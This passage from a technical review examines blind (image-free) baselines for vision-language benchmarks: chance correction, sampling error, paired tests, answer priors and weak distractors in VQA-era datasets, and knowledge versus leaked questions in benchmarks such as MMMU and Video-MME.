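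The ratio also becomes unreliable when sighted accuracy is close to chance. On multiple-choice questions from ViRL39K, a collection of training questions for VLMs, InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images, only 2.6 points above chance. Its retention was −2.4, with a 95% interval from about −18 to 6.5. Gemma 3 scored below chance with the images, so Ye and colleagues left its ratio undefined. Readers can spot such cases only if a paper reports the blind, sighted and chance figures along with the ratio.

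### Sampling error

A model that guesses at random will rarely score exactly 25% on four-option questions. The standard error, which measures how much a score varies by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) for an expected accuracy *p* and *N* independent questions. With 500 questions and *p* = 25%, it is 1.9 points, and about 95% of random guessers would score between 21.2% and 28.8%. A blind score of 28% is therefore consistent with random guessing.

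With 2,000 questions, the standard error is just under 1 point and the range narrows to 23.1% to 26.9%. A score of 28% is then clearly above chance, since random guessing would land that far from 25% about once in 500 tries. The difference may still be too small to matter, because *K* is only 4%.

Correcting for guessing increases the uncertainty. A blind score of 46% on 500 questions has a 95% interval of about 42% to 50%. The corresponding interval for *K*, the share of known questions, is 22% to 34%.

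These calculations treat the questions as independent, but often they are not, because a benchmark may have several questions about the same picture or many from one template. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit. In the extreme case, 2,000 questions form 500 groups of four, and the model always gets a whole group right or wrong. The 2,000 questions then give no more information than 500 independent ones, and the score of 28% would again be within sampling error of chance.

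Such errors may be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical language-model evaluations understate standard errors by 40% to 60%. If the standard error were understated by that much here, even the score of 28% on 2,000 questions would not be clearly above chance.

Ratios are especially uncertain because they divide one noisy difference by another. Ye and colleagues estimated 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the questions. For BLINK, which has 1,901 questions, the interval for corrected retention runs from 0.09 to 0.45. For MathVerse it runs from 0.57 to 0.74, so the difference between the two benchmarks is too large for sampling error to explain.

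### Comparing the runs question by question

Blind and sighted runs can be compared more sensitively because they use the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses exams as an analogy. If two students take the same exam, easier questions can't be the reason one scored higher, as they could be if the exams were different.

The tester sorts the questions by whether the model got them right in each run, as *JMed48k* (2026) does for questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Here is an invented result for 500 questions:

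| | Right without image | Wrong without image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with image** | 200 | 60 |
| **Wrong with image** | 30 | 210 |

Sighted accuracy is 52% and blind accuracy is 46%, a gap of 6 points. If the tester treats the runs as two separate samples, the standard error of the gap is about 3.2 points. The gap is then 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

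McNemar's test uses only the 90 questions that the model got right in one run and wrong in the other. If the image made no difference, about half of these would be right only with the image and half only without it. The actual split is 60 to 30. Dividing the difference by the square root of the total, 30/√90, gives 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the image helped.

The paired test's advantage depends on how often the runs agree. If the accuracies stayed the same but the runs disagreed on 250 questions, split 140 to 110, the difference would be 30/√250, or 1.9 standard errors. That is no better than treating the runs as separate samples. Readers need the result for each question to use the paired test, which is another reason for testers to save every reply.

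Luck produces many cases in which a model gets a question right only without the image, so the 30 such questions here don't show that the pictures misled the model. Under the know-or-guess assumption, with independent guesses, a model that scores 25% blind and 50% sighted should get 12.5% of all questions right only in the blind run.

The same test can compare two models within one condition. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) used it on 547 questions from Video-MME, a benchmark about videos. With the original videos, Qwen scored 64.4% and InternVL2 60.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The evidence that the models differ was stronger, and statistically significant, when a black screen replaced the videos (*p* = 0.0008).

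A non-significant result is not evidence that two scores are equal, since the sample may be too small to detect a difference. To claim that a model is at chance, or that two models have the same blind accuracy, a tester should choose a margin in advance and test whether the difference is smaller than that. *Accuracy Without Grounding* used a 5-point margin for one pair of models shown black screens and found them equivalent (*p* = 0.031).

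### Scores below chance

Blind scores are sometimes well below chance, which random guessing doesn't explain. Chen and colleagues gave text-only language models the questions from SEED, a benchmark about images, for which random choice scores 24.3%. They ran each model once with no examples in the prompt and once with two worked examples:

| Model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.1% | 26.8% |
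| Qwen1.5-72B | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 7.6% | 32.6% |
| Phi-2 | 26.4% | 6.9% |

The likely cause is refusals, which count as wrong answers, whereas a random guess is sometimes right. Chen and colleagues say that the examples reduce refusals and help models answer in the expected format. With them, Qwen1.5-72B went from well below chance to 16 points above it, so its first score was useless as a measure of how many questions can be answered from the text alone. The examples did not help Phi-2, however.

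Chen and colleagues point to the near-random scores of text-only models on their own benchmark, MMStar, as evidence that it requires vision. But GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2% on it, about half the random-choice score of 24.6%, even with two examples in the prompt. On questions about the overall content of a picture, it scored 2.4%. The best text-only score, 26.4%, came from the smallest model they tested, Qwen1.5-1.8B, and they suggest that this was because it refused least often. GPT-4 Turbo's score is therefore weak evidence that the text contains no clues. (Chen and colleagues had also used GPT-4 Turbo to help filter out questions, which would lower its score on the rest.)

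The scoring rule also affects the chance level. GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2% on MMBench without examples, close to its 10.1% on SEED. But Chen and colleagues list the random-choice score for MMBench as 0.0%. They don't explain why, though the rule that a model must be right in every rotation would account for it. If so, GPT-4 Turbo scored well above chance on MMBench and well below it on SEED.

If the tester has counted refusals separately, the score can be adjusted for them. Kanzow and colleagues describe a rule that Lindquist proposed in 1951, which gives 1/*k* of a point for each *k*-option question left blank. Suppose a model refuses 600 of 1,000 four-option questions, gets 160 right and gets 240 wrong. Its raw score is 16%, but with a quarter of a point for each refusal it is 31%, which is 6 points above chance. Holzinger's formula also puts the model above chance, estimating that it knew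 the answers to 160 − 240/3 = 80 questions, or 8%.

Both rules score a refusal as if the model had no information about the answer, which may be too pessimistic. Frary cites studies in which people returned to questions they had left blank and scored above chance on them. A model that refuses may likewise have some information about the answer, so having it answer every question is better than correcting the score for refusals.

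If a model rarely refuses to answer and still scores below chance, the distractors may be drawing it away from the correct answer. Its sighted score can help rule out simpler problems. On the multiple-choice questions from ViRL39K, where chance level is 26.8%, Gemma 3 scored 8.6% without images and 13.5% with them. Missing images can't explain the 13.5%, so the tester should first check whether the scoring program is reading the model's answers correctly.

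## Answer habits and weak wrong options in early VQA datasets

Agrawal and colleagues released the VQA dataset in 2015 with blind tests, on which models already scored high. These models were much simpler than today's VLMs and were trained on the dataset's own questions to choose among its 1,000 most common answers. The question-only model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Training on hundreds of thousands of similar questions let it learn which answers the dataset favored.

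### Answer priors in the first VQA dataset

These are the multiple-choice results for photographs:

| Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66% | 70.81% | 0.39% | 1.15% |
| Image only | 30.53% | 69.87% | 0.45% | 3.76% |
| Most common answer for the question type | 39.45% | 71.02% | 35.86% | 13.34% |
| Question only, LSTM | 54.75% | 78.22% | 36.82% | 38.78% |
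| Question only, larger LSTM | 55.88% | 78.45% | 35.91% | 41.13% |
| Larger LSTM with image | 62.70% | 80.52% | 38.22% | 53.01% |

Always answering "yes" scored almost 30%, because "yes" was an option for every question and 38% of the questions were yes/no questions. Random guessing among the 18 options, which would score about 6%, is therefore a poor baseline here. The image-only model did hardly any better than always answering "yes". It did not see the question, and its scores suggest that it mostly learned to say "yes".

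Adding the image to the larger LSTM raised accuracy by only 6.8 points. Most of this gain came from the "other" questions, where accuracy rose 11.9 points, compared with about 2 points for yes/no and number questions. When the models answered freely instead of choosing from options, adding the image lowered accuracy on "How many" questions from 43.8% to 40.3%.

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured some of the answer priors behind these scores. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes" would score 87% without reading the rest of the question.

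That last figure arises because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures. Someone looking at a street with no clock tower is unlikely to ask whether there is one, so the question itself is evidence that the answer is "yes". Agrawal and colleagues had told the writers to ask only questions that required the image. Most of the writers probably thought they were doing so, since a question about a clock tower does seem to need the picture.

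People who guess without the picture don't know these patterns. In free-form answering, people who saw only the question scored 40.81%, while the smaller LSTM scored 48.76%. On yes/no questions, people scored 67.60%, slightly less than a program that always answers "yes".

Making each answer equally common across the whole dataset would not solve the problem. Goyal and colleagues point out that the answer to questions starting "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, while the answer to those starting "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time. Such biases can cancel out in the totals and still help a model that reads the question. To address this, they built VQA v2, in which most questions have a second, similar picture with a different answer.

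### Visual7W and the options-only model

Visual7W (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015) avoided some of these problems. It has no yes/no questions and gives four options for each question. For the questions with written answers, workers wrote three plausible wrong options after seeing the question and the right answer, but not the picture.

Zhu and colleagues then asked groups of five people to answer without the pictures and took the majority vote. Accuracy was 35.3%, about 10 points above chance. It was highest on "why" questions, at 43.9%, which the researchers attributed to common sense. Common sense did not always help, though. When asked why there was a rope in one picture, people guessed that it was for hitting tether balls, but it was for tying up boats. With the pictures, people scored 96.6% across the whole dataset, including questions that asked them to pick out a region of the image.

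A question-only LSTM scored 46.2%, well above people who also answered without the images. The difference was largest on "when" questions, where the LSTM scored 69.3% and people scored 39.3%. Unlike the people, the LSTM had trained on the dataset and could learn its answer priors.

*Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) found that the options gave away answers even without the questions. Most models at the time took an image and a question and chose from a fixed list of common answers. The paper's model also took a candidate answer and predicted whether it was correct for that image and question.

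The model represents the image, the question and one option as three lists of numbers. For the question and the option, it averages the vectors of their words, which discards word order. It joins the three lists into a single vector *x* and computes

*y* = σ(*W*₂ max(0, *W*₁*x*) + *b*)

where *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* are learned in training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A *y* near 1 means that the option is probably correct. The model does this separately for each of the four options and picks the one with the highest *y*. During training it sees right options labeled as right and distractors labeled as wrong.

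This design makes partial-input baselines easy, because the researchers can leave the image, the question or both out of *x* and train again:

| Inputs | All questions | "When" | "Why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | 74.3% | 57.1% |
| Options and question | 58.5% | 76.8% | 64.5% |
| Options and image | 63.8% | 81.9% | 64.4% |
| Options, question and image | 67.1% | 82.1% | 68.0% |

With the options alone, the model was right more than half the time, compared with 25% by chance. It scored each option separately and chose the one with the highest score. Its margin over chance was about two thirds of what it was with all the inputs. The version without the question scored 63.8%, compared with 62.2% for the best earlier system that Jabri and colleagues list, which had both the question and the image.

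A transfer experiment suggests that much of this came from answer habits specific to Visual7W. Jabri and colleagues trained the model on VQA and tested it on Visual7W. Accuracy without the question fell from 63.8% to 29.4%, close to chance, although both datasets use photographs from the same collection. Accuracy without the image fell from 58.5% to 41.1%. General knowledge about which answers suit which pictures should have carried over better.

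### How the distractors gave answers away

Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, traced the options-only score to a mismatch between right answers and distractors. The training set has 69,817 questions but only 19,503 different right answers, so each is the right answer to 3.6 questions on average. If the distractors had been drawn evenly from the same pool, each of these answers would also appear as a distractor about 10.7 times, but the actual average was 7.2. People writing wrong answers from scratch often wrote ones that were rarely or never the right answer to any question.

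Chao and colleagues turned this into a counting rule. For an option that appears in the training set, with *K* distractors per question, it estimates the probability of being correct as

(times correct)/(times correct + times a distractor/*K*)

An option that was correct 6 times and a distractor 6 times gets a value of 6/(6 + 6/3), or 0.75. One that was correct once and a distractor 9 times gets 0.25. Options that never appeared in training get 0.5. Choosing the option with the highest value scored 48.73% on the test questions, not far below the trained options-only model's 52.9%.

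The distractors had another weakness, because people could often rule them out from the picture without reading the question. For example, the options for "What animal is running?" might be a dog, a tiger, a lion and a cat. All four are plausible to someone who hasn't seen the picture, but if the picture shows a dog in a park, the answer is obvious even without the question. In a test on 1,000 items, people who saw the image and options but not the question scored 75.3%, compared with 88.4% when they also saw the question.

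### New distractors from old answers

Chao and colleagues proposed three rules for distractors. A distractor should be as plausible as the right answer to someone who sees only the question, and it should be plausible to someone who sees only the image. It should also be the right answer elsewhere in the dataset about as often as the correct option is, so that a model can't identify the correct option by how often it appears as an answer.

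A single distractor can rarely fit both the question and the image, because an answer that does is usually correct. If the question is "What vehicle is pictured?" and the picture shows a train, the only answer that fits both is "a train". Chao and colleagues therefore used two kinds of distractor for each question:

- Three are right answers to similar questions about other pictures, such as other vehicles. The question cannot rule these out.
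- Three are right answers to other questions about the same picture, such as the color of the sky. The image cannot rule these out.

Each of the six is the right answer to some question, so the counting rule no longer works. Software selects them, so no one has to write new distractors. It also removes candidates that overlap with the right answer ("daytime" and "during the daytime") or are too close to it in meaning according to WordNet, a database of word relations. This filter rates "lady" and "woman" as less similar than "cat" and "dog", and it can leave a question with two right answers.

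These are the results on Visual7W, where the number of options rises from four to seven:

| Inputs | Original distractors | New distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| Options only | 52.9% | 17.7% |
| Options and image | 62.4% | 23.6% |
| Options and question | 58.2% | 37.8% |
| Options, question and image | 65.7% | 52.0% |
| People with everything | 88.4% | 84.1% |

The new distractors cut the options-only advantage from 27.9 points above chance to 3.4. They were less effective when the model was also given the question. The vision-blind gap grew from 7.5 to 14.2 points, but chance-corrected retention fell only from 82% to 62%.

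Part of the remaining blind accuracy comes from the distractors taken from the same picture. They answer different questions, so they often don't fit the one asked. When Chao and colleagues used only these distractors, the model scored 84.1% both with and without the image. In the combined set, a model that reads the question can often discard three of the seven options and choose among the other four, so the effective chance level is closer to 25% than to 14.3%. Retention would be 47% if measured from 25%.

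The new distractors also separated models slightly better. A more elaborate model that focuses on parts of the image beat the simple one by 1.4 points with the original VQA options and by 3 points with the new ones. However, blind accuracy on VQA, with only the question and options, fell only a little, from 58.0% to 54.4%. Accuracy with the image as well fell from 64.6% to 63.7%. VQA has many yes/no questions, and the only sensible distractor for "yes" is "no", so no choice of distractors can remove the prior that favors "yes".

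### VQA-CP: changing the priors between training and test

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), some of whom had helped create VQA, arranged for models to learn answer priors that would be wrong in the test, instead of removing the priors. Their paper, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

"Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer" merges VQA's training and validation questions and groups them by opening words and right answer. For example, questions that start "What color is the" and have the answer "white" form one group, and those with the answer "black" form another. A program then assigns each whole group to either the training set or the test set, until about a third of the data is in the test set. As far as possible, the words and answers in the test set also appear in the training set. The two sets contain the same kinds of photograph,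 but the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model on the original split and again on the new one. The models gave free-form answers:

| Model | Original VQA | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 35.13% | 8.39% |
| Question only | 48.23% | 20.16% |
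| The same design with the image | 54.40% | 23.51% |
| Neural Module Networks | 54.83% | 29.64% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 55.86% | 26.88% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 60.97% | 34.39% |

The question-only model lost 28.1 points, which is unsurprising because it had only priors to rely on. More importantly, models with the image lost about as much, with MCB falling by 26.6 points.

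A plain blind test could not have shown this. On the original split, MCB scored 12.7 points more than the question-only model, so the image helped. But that comparison doesn't show how MCB got its other 48 points. It might have used each dog's color or answered "white" because that was usually right, and either would give the same score. VQA-CP separates the two, because a model that uses the dog's color should still do well when most of the dogs are black. The ranking of models also changed on VQA-CP, where Neural Module Networks overtook Stacked Attention Networks.

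The drop does not measure how much of the original accuracy came from priors, because VQA-CP is a very severe test. No pairing of question type and answer appears in both the training and test sets. If "black" is never the answer to "What color is the" in training, a model must learn from other question types that it is a possible answer. The split is even harsher for yes/no questions. If all the "no" answers for a question type go into training and all the "yes" answers into the test, a model can get every training question of that type right by always answering "no", without using the image. MCB's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 81.62% to 37.96%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy on questions with other kinds of answer fell less, from 52.16% to 39.90%.

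### Do options still give answers away?

Recent benchmarks still have clues in the wording, but the clearest recent check found much smaller effects than in Visual7W. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, applied a fixed rule to the text of the questions and options in six video benchmarks. The rule involves no AI model and no training. They also tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with and without the videos:

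| Benchmark | Chance | Text rule | Gemini, no video | Gemini with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% |

The text rule beat chance on all six, by 2.9 to 9.7 points. The counting rule of Chao and colleagues beat chance by almost 24 points on Visual7W, but it had learned from tens of thousands of training questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that newer options are better. The text rule also reads the question, so its advantage may not come from the options alone.

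In another test, Piercy and colleagues removed both the question and the options, leaving only the video and an instruction to output a letter. Gemini's accuracy fell to about chance, which shows that it gained little from favoring certain letters. Because the options were removed, the result doesn't show that their wording is harmless.

The weakness that Chao and colleagues found when people had the image but no question is still common. On multiple-choice questions in the Polish benchmark from *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, six model configurations scored 39.5% to 56.0% with the image and options but no question. Random guessing would score only 0.38% under the benchmark's all-rotations rule. The best configuration, Qwen3.5-397B in thinking mode, lost 10 points without the question and 37 without the image. The models scored this well even though the developers, while building the benchmark, had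 looked for items that models often got right without the question and had rewritten the questions or replaced distractors.

One question in the SEED benchmark asks which object in the image has a green blanket on its back, and the options are a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, found that most people could answer it without the image, since only a horse has a back that would carry a blanket. Most could also choose the right option without seeing the question, because the picture is full of horses. A blind test would show that the image is unnecessary, but not that the question is.

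Harder distractors still make it more difficult for a model to pick the right answer without seeing the question. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on six categories of question. Given the image and options but no question, the model averaged 42.4% accuracy with the original distractors and 32.5% with harder, automatically generated ones. When the question was included, accuracy fell less, from 54.3% to 47.6%.

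## World knowledge and leaked questions in general benchmarks

The question-only models of 2015 to 2017 learned only from the datasets themselves. They could learn that "tennis" was a common answer, but not what the capital of Nebraska is. A large language model learns such facts from web pages and books before anyone tests it on a benchmark, so balanced answers and better distractors do little to stop it from answering without the image.

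One visual benchmark includes the question "What is the capital of Nebraska?" In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen and colleagues suggest asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead, so that the model has to identify the state from the image. Another of their examples, "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", contains its own answer.

To find out how common such questions are, they gave the text of six benchmarks to eight language models and counted the questions that at least six of the eight got right. These made up 57.2% of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 46.2% of AI2D. If the models had guessed independently, at least six would have been right on about 0.4% of four-option questions.

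A language model may also have been trained on the benchmark itself, because many benchmarks are online with their answers and developers collect training data from the web in bulk. A blind score does not distinguish this leakage from knowledge. A model can learn that the capital of Nebraska is Lincoln from an encyclopedia or from a copy of the benchmark, and it gives the same answer either way.

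### Comparing the backbone, the blind VLM and the sighted VLM

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing 16 VLMs from 2023 and early 2024 in three ways. They gave the text of each question to the VLM's backbone language model, then to the VLM without the image, and then to the VLM with the image. They calculated two scores from the results:

- Multi-modal gain is their name for the vision-blind gap.
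- Multi-modal leakage is the VLM's blind accuracy minus the backbone's accuracy, or zero if the backbone did better.

The second score is based on the assumption that visual training should make a model better at using pictures, not at answering without them. If the VLM does better than its backbone when both are given only the text, Chen and colleagues conclude that benchmark questions were probably in the visual training data.

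These are some of their results on MMMU, the set of college-level questions from which MMMU-Pro comes. Random choice scores 22.1%.

| Model | Backbone | Blind VLM | Sighted VLM | Gain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 41.2% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 42.9% | 39.4% | 44.4% | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.9% | 29.9% | 34.4% | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Monkey-Chat | 19.8% | 32.4% | 37.1% | 4.7 | 12.6 |
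| Sphinx-X-MoE | 25.7% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 1.2 | 17.9 |

Across the 16 models, the images added an average of 5.8 points on MMMU, compared with 33.7 on SEED and 50.1 on MMBench. Chen and colleagues suggest that the VLMs' training data overlapped more with the subject matter of MMBench. A simpler explanation is that MMBench's questions are harder to answer without the images and that its scoring rule gives little credit for guessing.

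Gemini Pro Vision has a leakage score of zero because it did 3.5 points worse than its backbone. Its visual training data may still have contained MMMU questions, since visual training could have hurt its handling of text more than any leaked questions helped. The score also doesn't capture questions that leaked into the backbone's training data, because these raise the accuracy of both the backbone and the blind VLM and cancel out in the subtraction.

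### Sphinx-X-MoE and the effect of two examples

Sphinx-X-MoE, an open VLM from early 2024, has the highest leakage score on MMMU. Without images it scored 43.6%, almost as much as with them, while its backbone, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%. Chen and colleagues present the 17.9-point difference as a sign of leakage during visual training.

But the backbone took the test with no examples in the prompt, the condition in which refusals and badly formatted answers had probably lowered several scores on SEED. Chen and colleagues described the runs with two examples as more stable, but they used the runs without examples for the leakage scores, to match the way they had tested the VLMs. Using the other runs changes the scores a great deal:

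| Model and benchmark | Backbone, no examples | Backbone, two examples | Blind VLM | Leakage, no examples | Leakage, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx-X-MoE, MMMU | 25.7% | 35.1% | 43.6% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE, SEED | 13.5% | 35.8% | 39.9% | 26.4 | 4.1 |
| Monkey-Chat, MMMU | 19.8% | 30.6% | 32.4% | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Monkey-Chat, SEED | 7.6% | 32.6% | 36.1% | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4V, SEED | 10.1% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 18.3 | 1.6 |

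On MMMU, two examples remove just over half of Sphinx-X-MoE's apparent leakage. They remove at least 84% in the other four cases. The VLMs had no examples either, but they probably needed them less, because visual training usually includes many questions with short answers in a fixed format.

The remaining 8.5 points are too many to be sampling error on a set of about 900 questions. Leaked questions could explain them, but so could training on other exam questions from the same subjects, which would add knowledge and practice without including any of MMMU. A score this high also doesn't require visual training, since Qwen1.5-72B, a text-only model, reached 42.4% on MMMU with two examples. The leakage score is therefore best read as how much visual training raised text-only accuracy, whether through leaked questions or something else.

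Chen and colleagues also give examples of questions they believe leaked. One appears to need its image, yet 16 of 22 language models got it right. That is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems, because language models learn from similar text and often make the same guess. Among the 22,401 questions in the six benchmarks, a shared guess will sometimes be correct.

### Blind accuracy and model size

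If blind accuracy comes from knowledge, larger language models should score higher blind. Brown and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM from 2024 available with three sizes of language-model backbone. On MMMU, blind accuracy rose with backbone size, and moving from the smallest backbone to the largest raised accuracy more than adding the images did. The version with a 7-billion-parameter backbone scored 42.8% blind and 49.4% sighted.

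On VSI-Bench, the set of questions about videos of indoor scenes, blind scores stayed flat as the backbone grew. This fits the content of the two benchmarks, since a larger model stores more facts about anatomy and economics, which helps on MMMU, but has no more information about how many chairs are in a particular room.

However, larger models also memorize more of their training text, so size doesn't show whether the knowledge is general or comes from the benchmark. Brown and colleagues found evidence against a third possibility, that models exploit regularities within MMMU. When they trained a text-only model on part of the benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, its score hardly changed.

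They also ran the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks without the images:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|
| MMMU | 52.3% |
| Video-MME | 46.6% |
| CV-Bench | 44.8% |
| VSI-Bench | 34.0% |

CV-Bench contains questions about counting, position and depth, many with only two options. Its chance level is 41.8%, and GPT-4o scored only 3 points higher, while its score on MMMU was roughly twice the chance level. Both scores may be slightly low, because Brown and colleagues counted refusals as wrong and limited replies to ten tokens, which left GPT-4o no room to work through a problem before answering.

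Small models can now do about as well without the image as GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of 2023, which scored 42.0% on MMMU when given two examples. *MMGist* reports an average of 51.2% for five inexpensive models from different companies, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 2026. Each model answered every question eight times without the image. In *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, the text-only Qwen3-8B, from 2025, scored 46.2%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 51%. The tests used different prompts and selections of questions, so small differences between these scores mean little.

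Without seeing the charts, Qwen3-8B scored only 1% on ChartQA. A model is unlikely to know the height of a bar in a chart it has not seen, and ChartQA's free-form answers are hard to guess.

### Four frontier models on six benchmarks

For *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues tested four stronger models that now have successors: Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

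Three of the benchmarks were general: MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU (900 questions about academic videos) and Video-MME (2,700 questions about videos of many kinds). The other three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The blind runs used silent omission, and all the models used extended reasoning in both conditions.

Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the top. These ratios are not corrected for guessing.

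Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. Here are the resulting blind accuracies, each followed by the sighted accuracy:

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% / 76.0% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% |
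| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% / 81.0% | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% |

Two of these results contradict the claim in *Mirage* that blind accuracy was larger than the vision-blind gap for every model and benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy was 32.1% on MicroVQA, with a gap of 36.7 points, and 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, with a gap of 39.9 points. The model kept 47% to 55% of its sighted accuracy on the three benchmarks in the table. To average 70% over all six, it would have had to keep about 90% on the other three. That is possible, but the 70–80% average is a poor guide to this model's results on individual benchmarks.

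Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks with images, but lower without them. Blind accuracy therefore doesn't always rise as models improve. The newer model may have relied less on the text, or it may have refused to answer more often because the image was missing. Counting refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that VLMs learn to answer without using the image because training rewards them for producing the right next token, however they arrive at it. Ahmed and colleagues make the same argument mathematically. If the text of the training questions nearly determines the answers, a model that ignores the images can get almost as low a training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) as one that uses them, and more data of the same kind won't widen the gap.

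How much the image adds varies widely by subject. Ahmed and colleagues compared blind and sighted accuracy in ten domains, using five models run through APIs. The image added 1.2 points in one domain and 77.3 in another, so an average across domains depends heavily on which ones the tester includes.

### Video benchmarks

In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Jae Joong Lee tested 20 VLMs released between mid-2024 and late 2025 on 600 Video-MME questions, 100 from each of six types. Lee ran every question once with the video and once with a black screen. The models' average accuracy was 54.5% with the video and 35.2% with the black screen, which is about 10 points above the 25% expected by chance.

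The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Black screen | Video | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23.7% | 55.2% | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.2% | 62.2% | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3% | 63.0% | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7% | 70.3% | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7% | 51.4% | 10.7 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 41.5% | 44.0% | 2.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 45.2% | 45.2% | 0.0 |

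Nemotron Nano 12B scored barely higher with the videos than without them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did no better than chance without them. Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B when shown a black screen but lower when shown the video, so the scores with video show only part of the difference between the two models.

The result for InternVL2.5-78B may be unreliable. To save memory, Lee ran the open models with more than 26 billion parameters in a compressed 4-bit form. InternVL2.5-78B had almost the same accuracy whether it received a black screen, a single frame or the whole video. A closely related model, InternVL2-76B, did worse with the video than without it. Compression may have damaged how these two models process images, although Qwen2.5-VL-72B did well with the same compression.

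Model size affected blind accuracy much less here than on MMMU. On the black screen, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model scored 36.2% and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 37.7%. General knowledge probably helps less with questions about what happened in a particular video.

In the detailed analysis of Video-MME, models answered 36–37% of questions correctly with a black screen, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. This share includes 30% that they also answered correctly with the video and 6–7% that they answered correctly only with the black screen. They answered another 31% correctly only with the video and got 32% wrong in both conditions. Lee overstates how much of the benchmark models can answer blind by describing about 70% of questions as answerable regardless of the video, which includes the 32% that the models got wrong both times.

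How much the video helped depended on the type of question. In three models that Lee examined more closely, it added 38 to 46 points on questions about attributes such as color, but at most 9 on questions about the order of events. On another benchmark, MVBench, models shown only a black screen answered 86% of the questions about scene transitions correctly, which Lee attributes to questions and options that describe the transition. They scored 28% on questions about whether an object had changed state, which give no such description.

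A large vision-blind gap doesn't show that a model follows what happens over time. Lee also showed 16 of the models a single frame from each video, and then all the frames in random order. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 35.1% on a black screen, 44.3% with one frame, 62.8% with shuffled frames and 63.8% with the original video. Most of the benefit came from seeing several different frames in any order, and restoring the original order added at most 7.8 points for any model.

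Piercy and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model from 2026, also scored above chance without the videos on all six benchmarks they tested it on.

### Testing for leakage

The difference between knowledge and leakage matters when a developer wants to repair a benchmark. Writing new questions solves leakage, at least until they spread online, but models can still answer them without the image if they ask for well-known facts.

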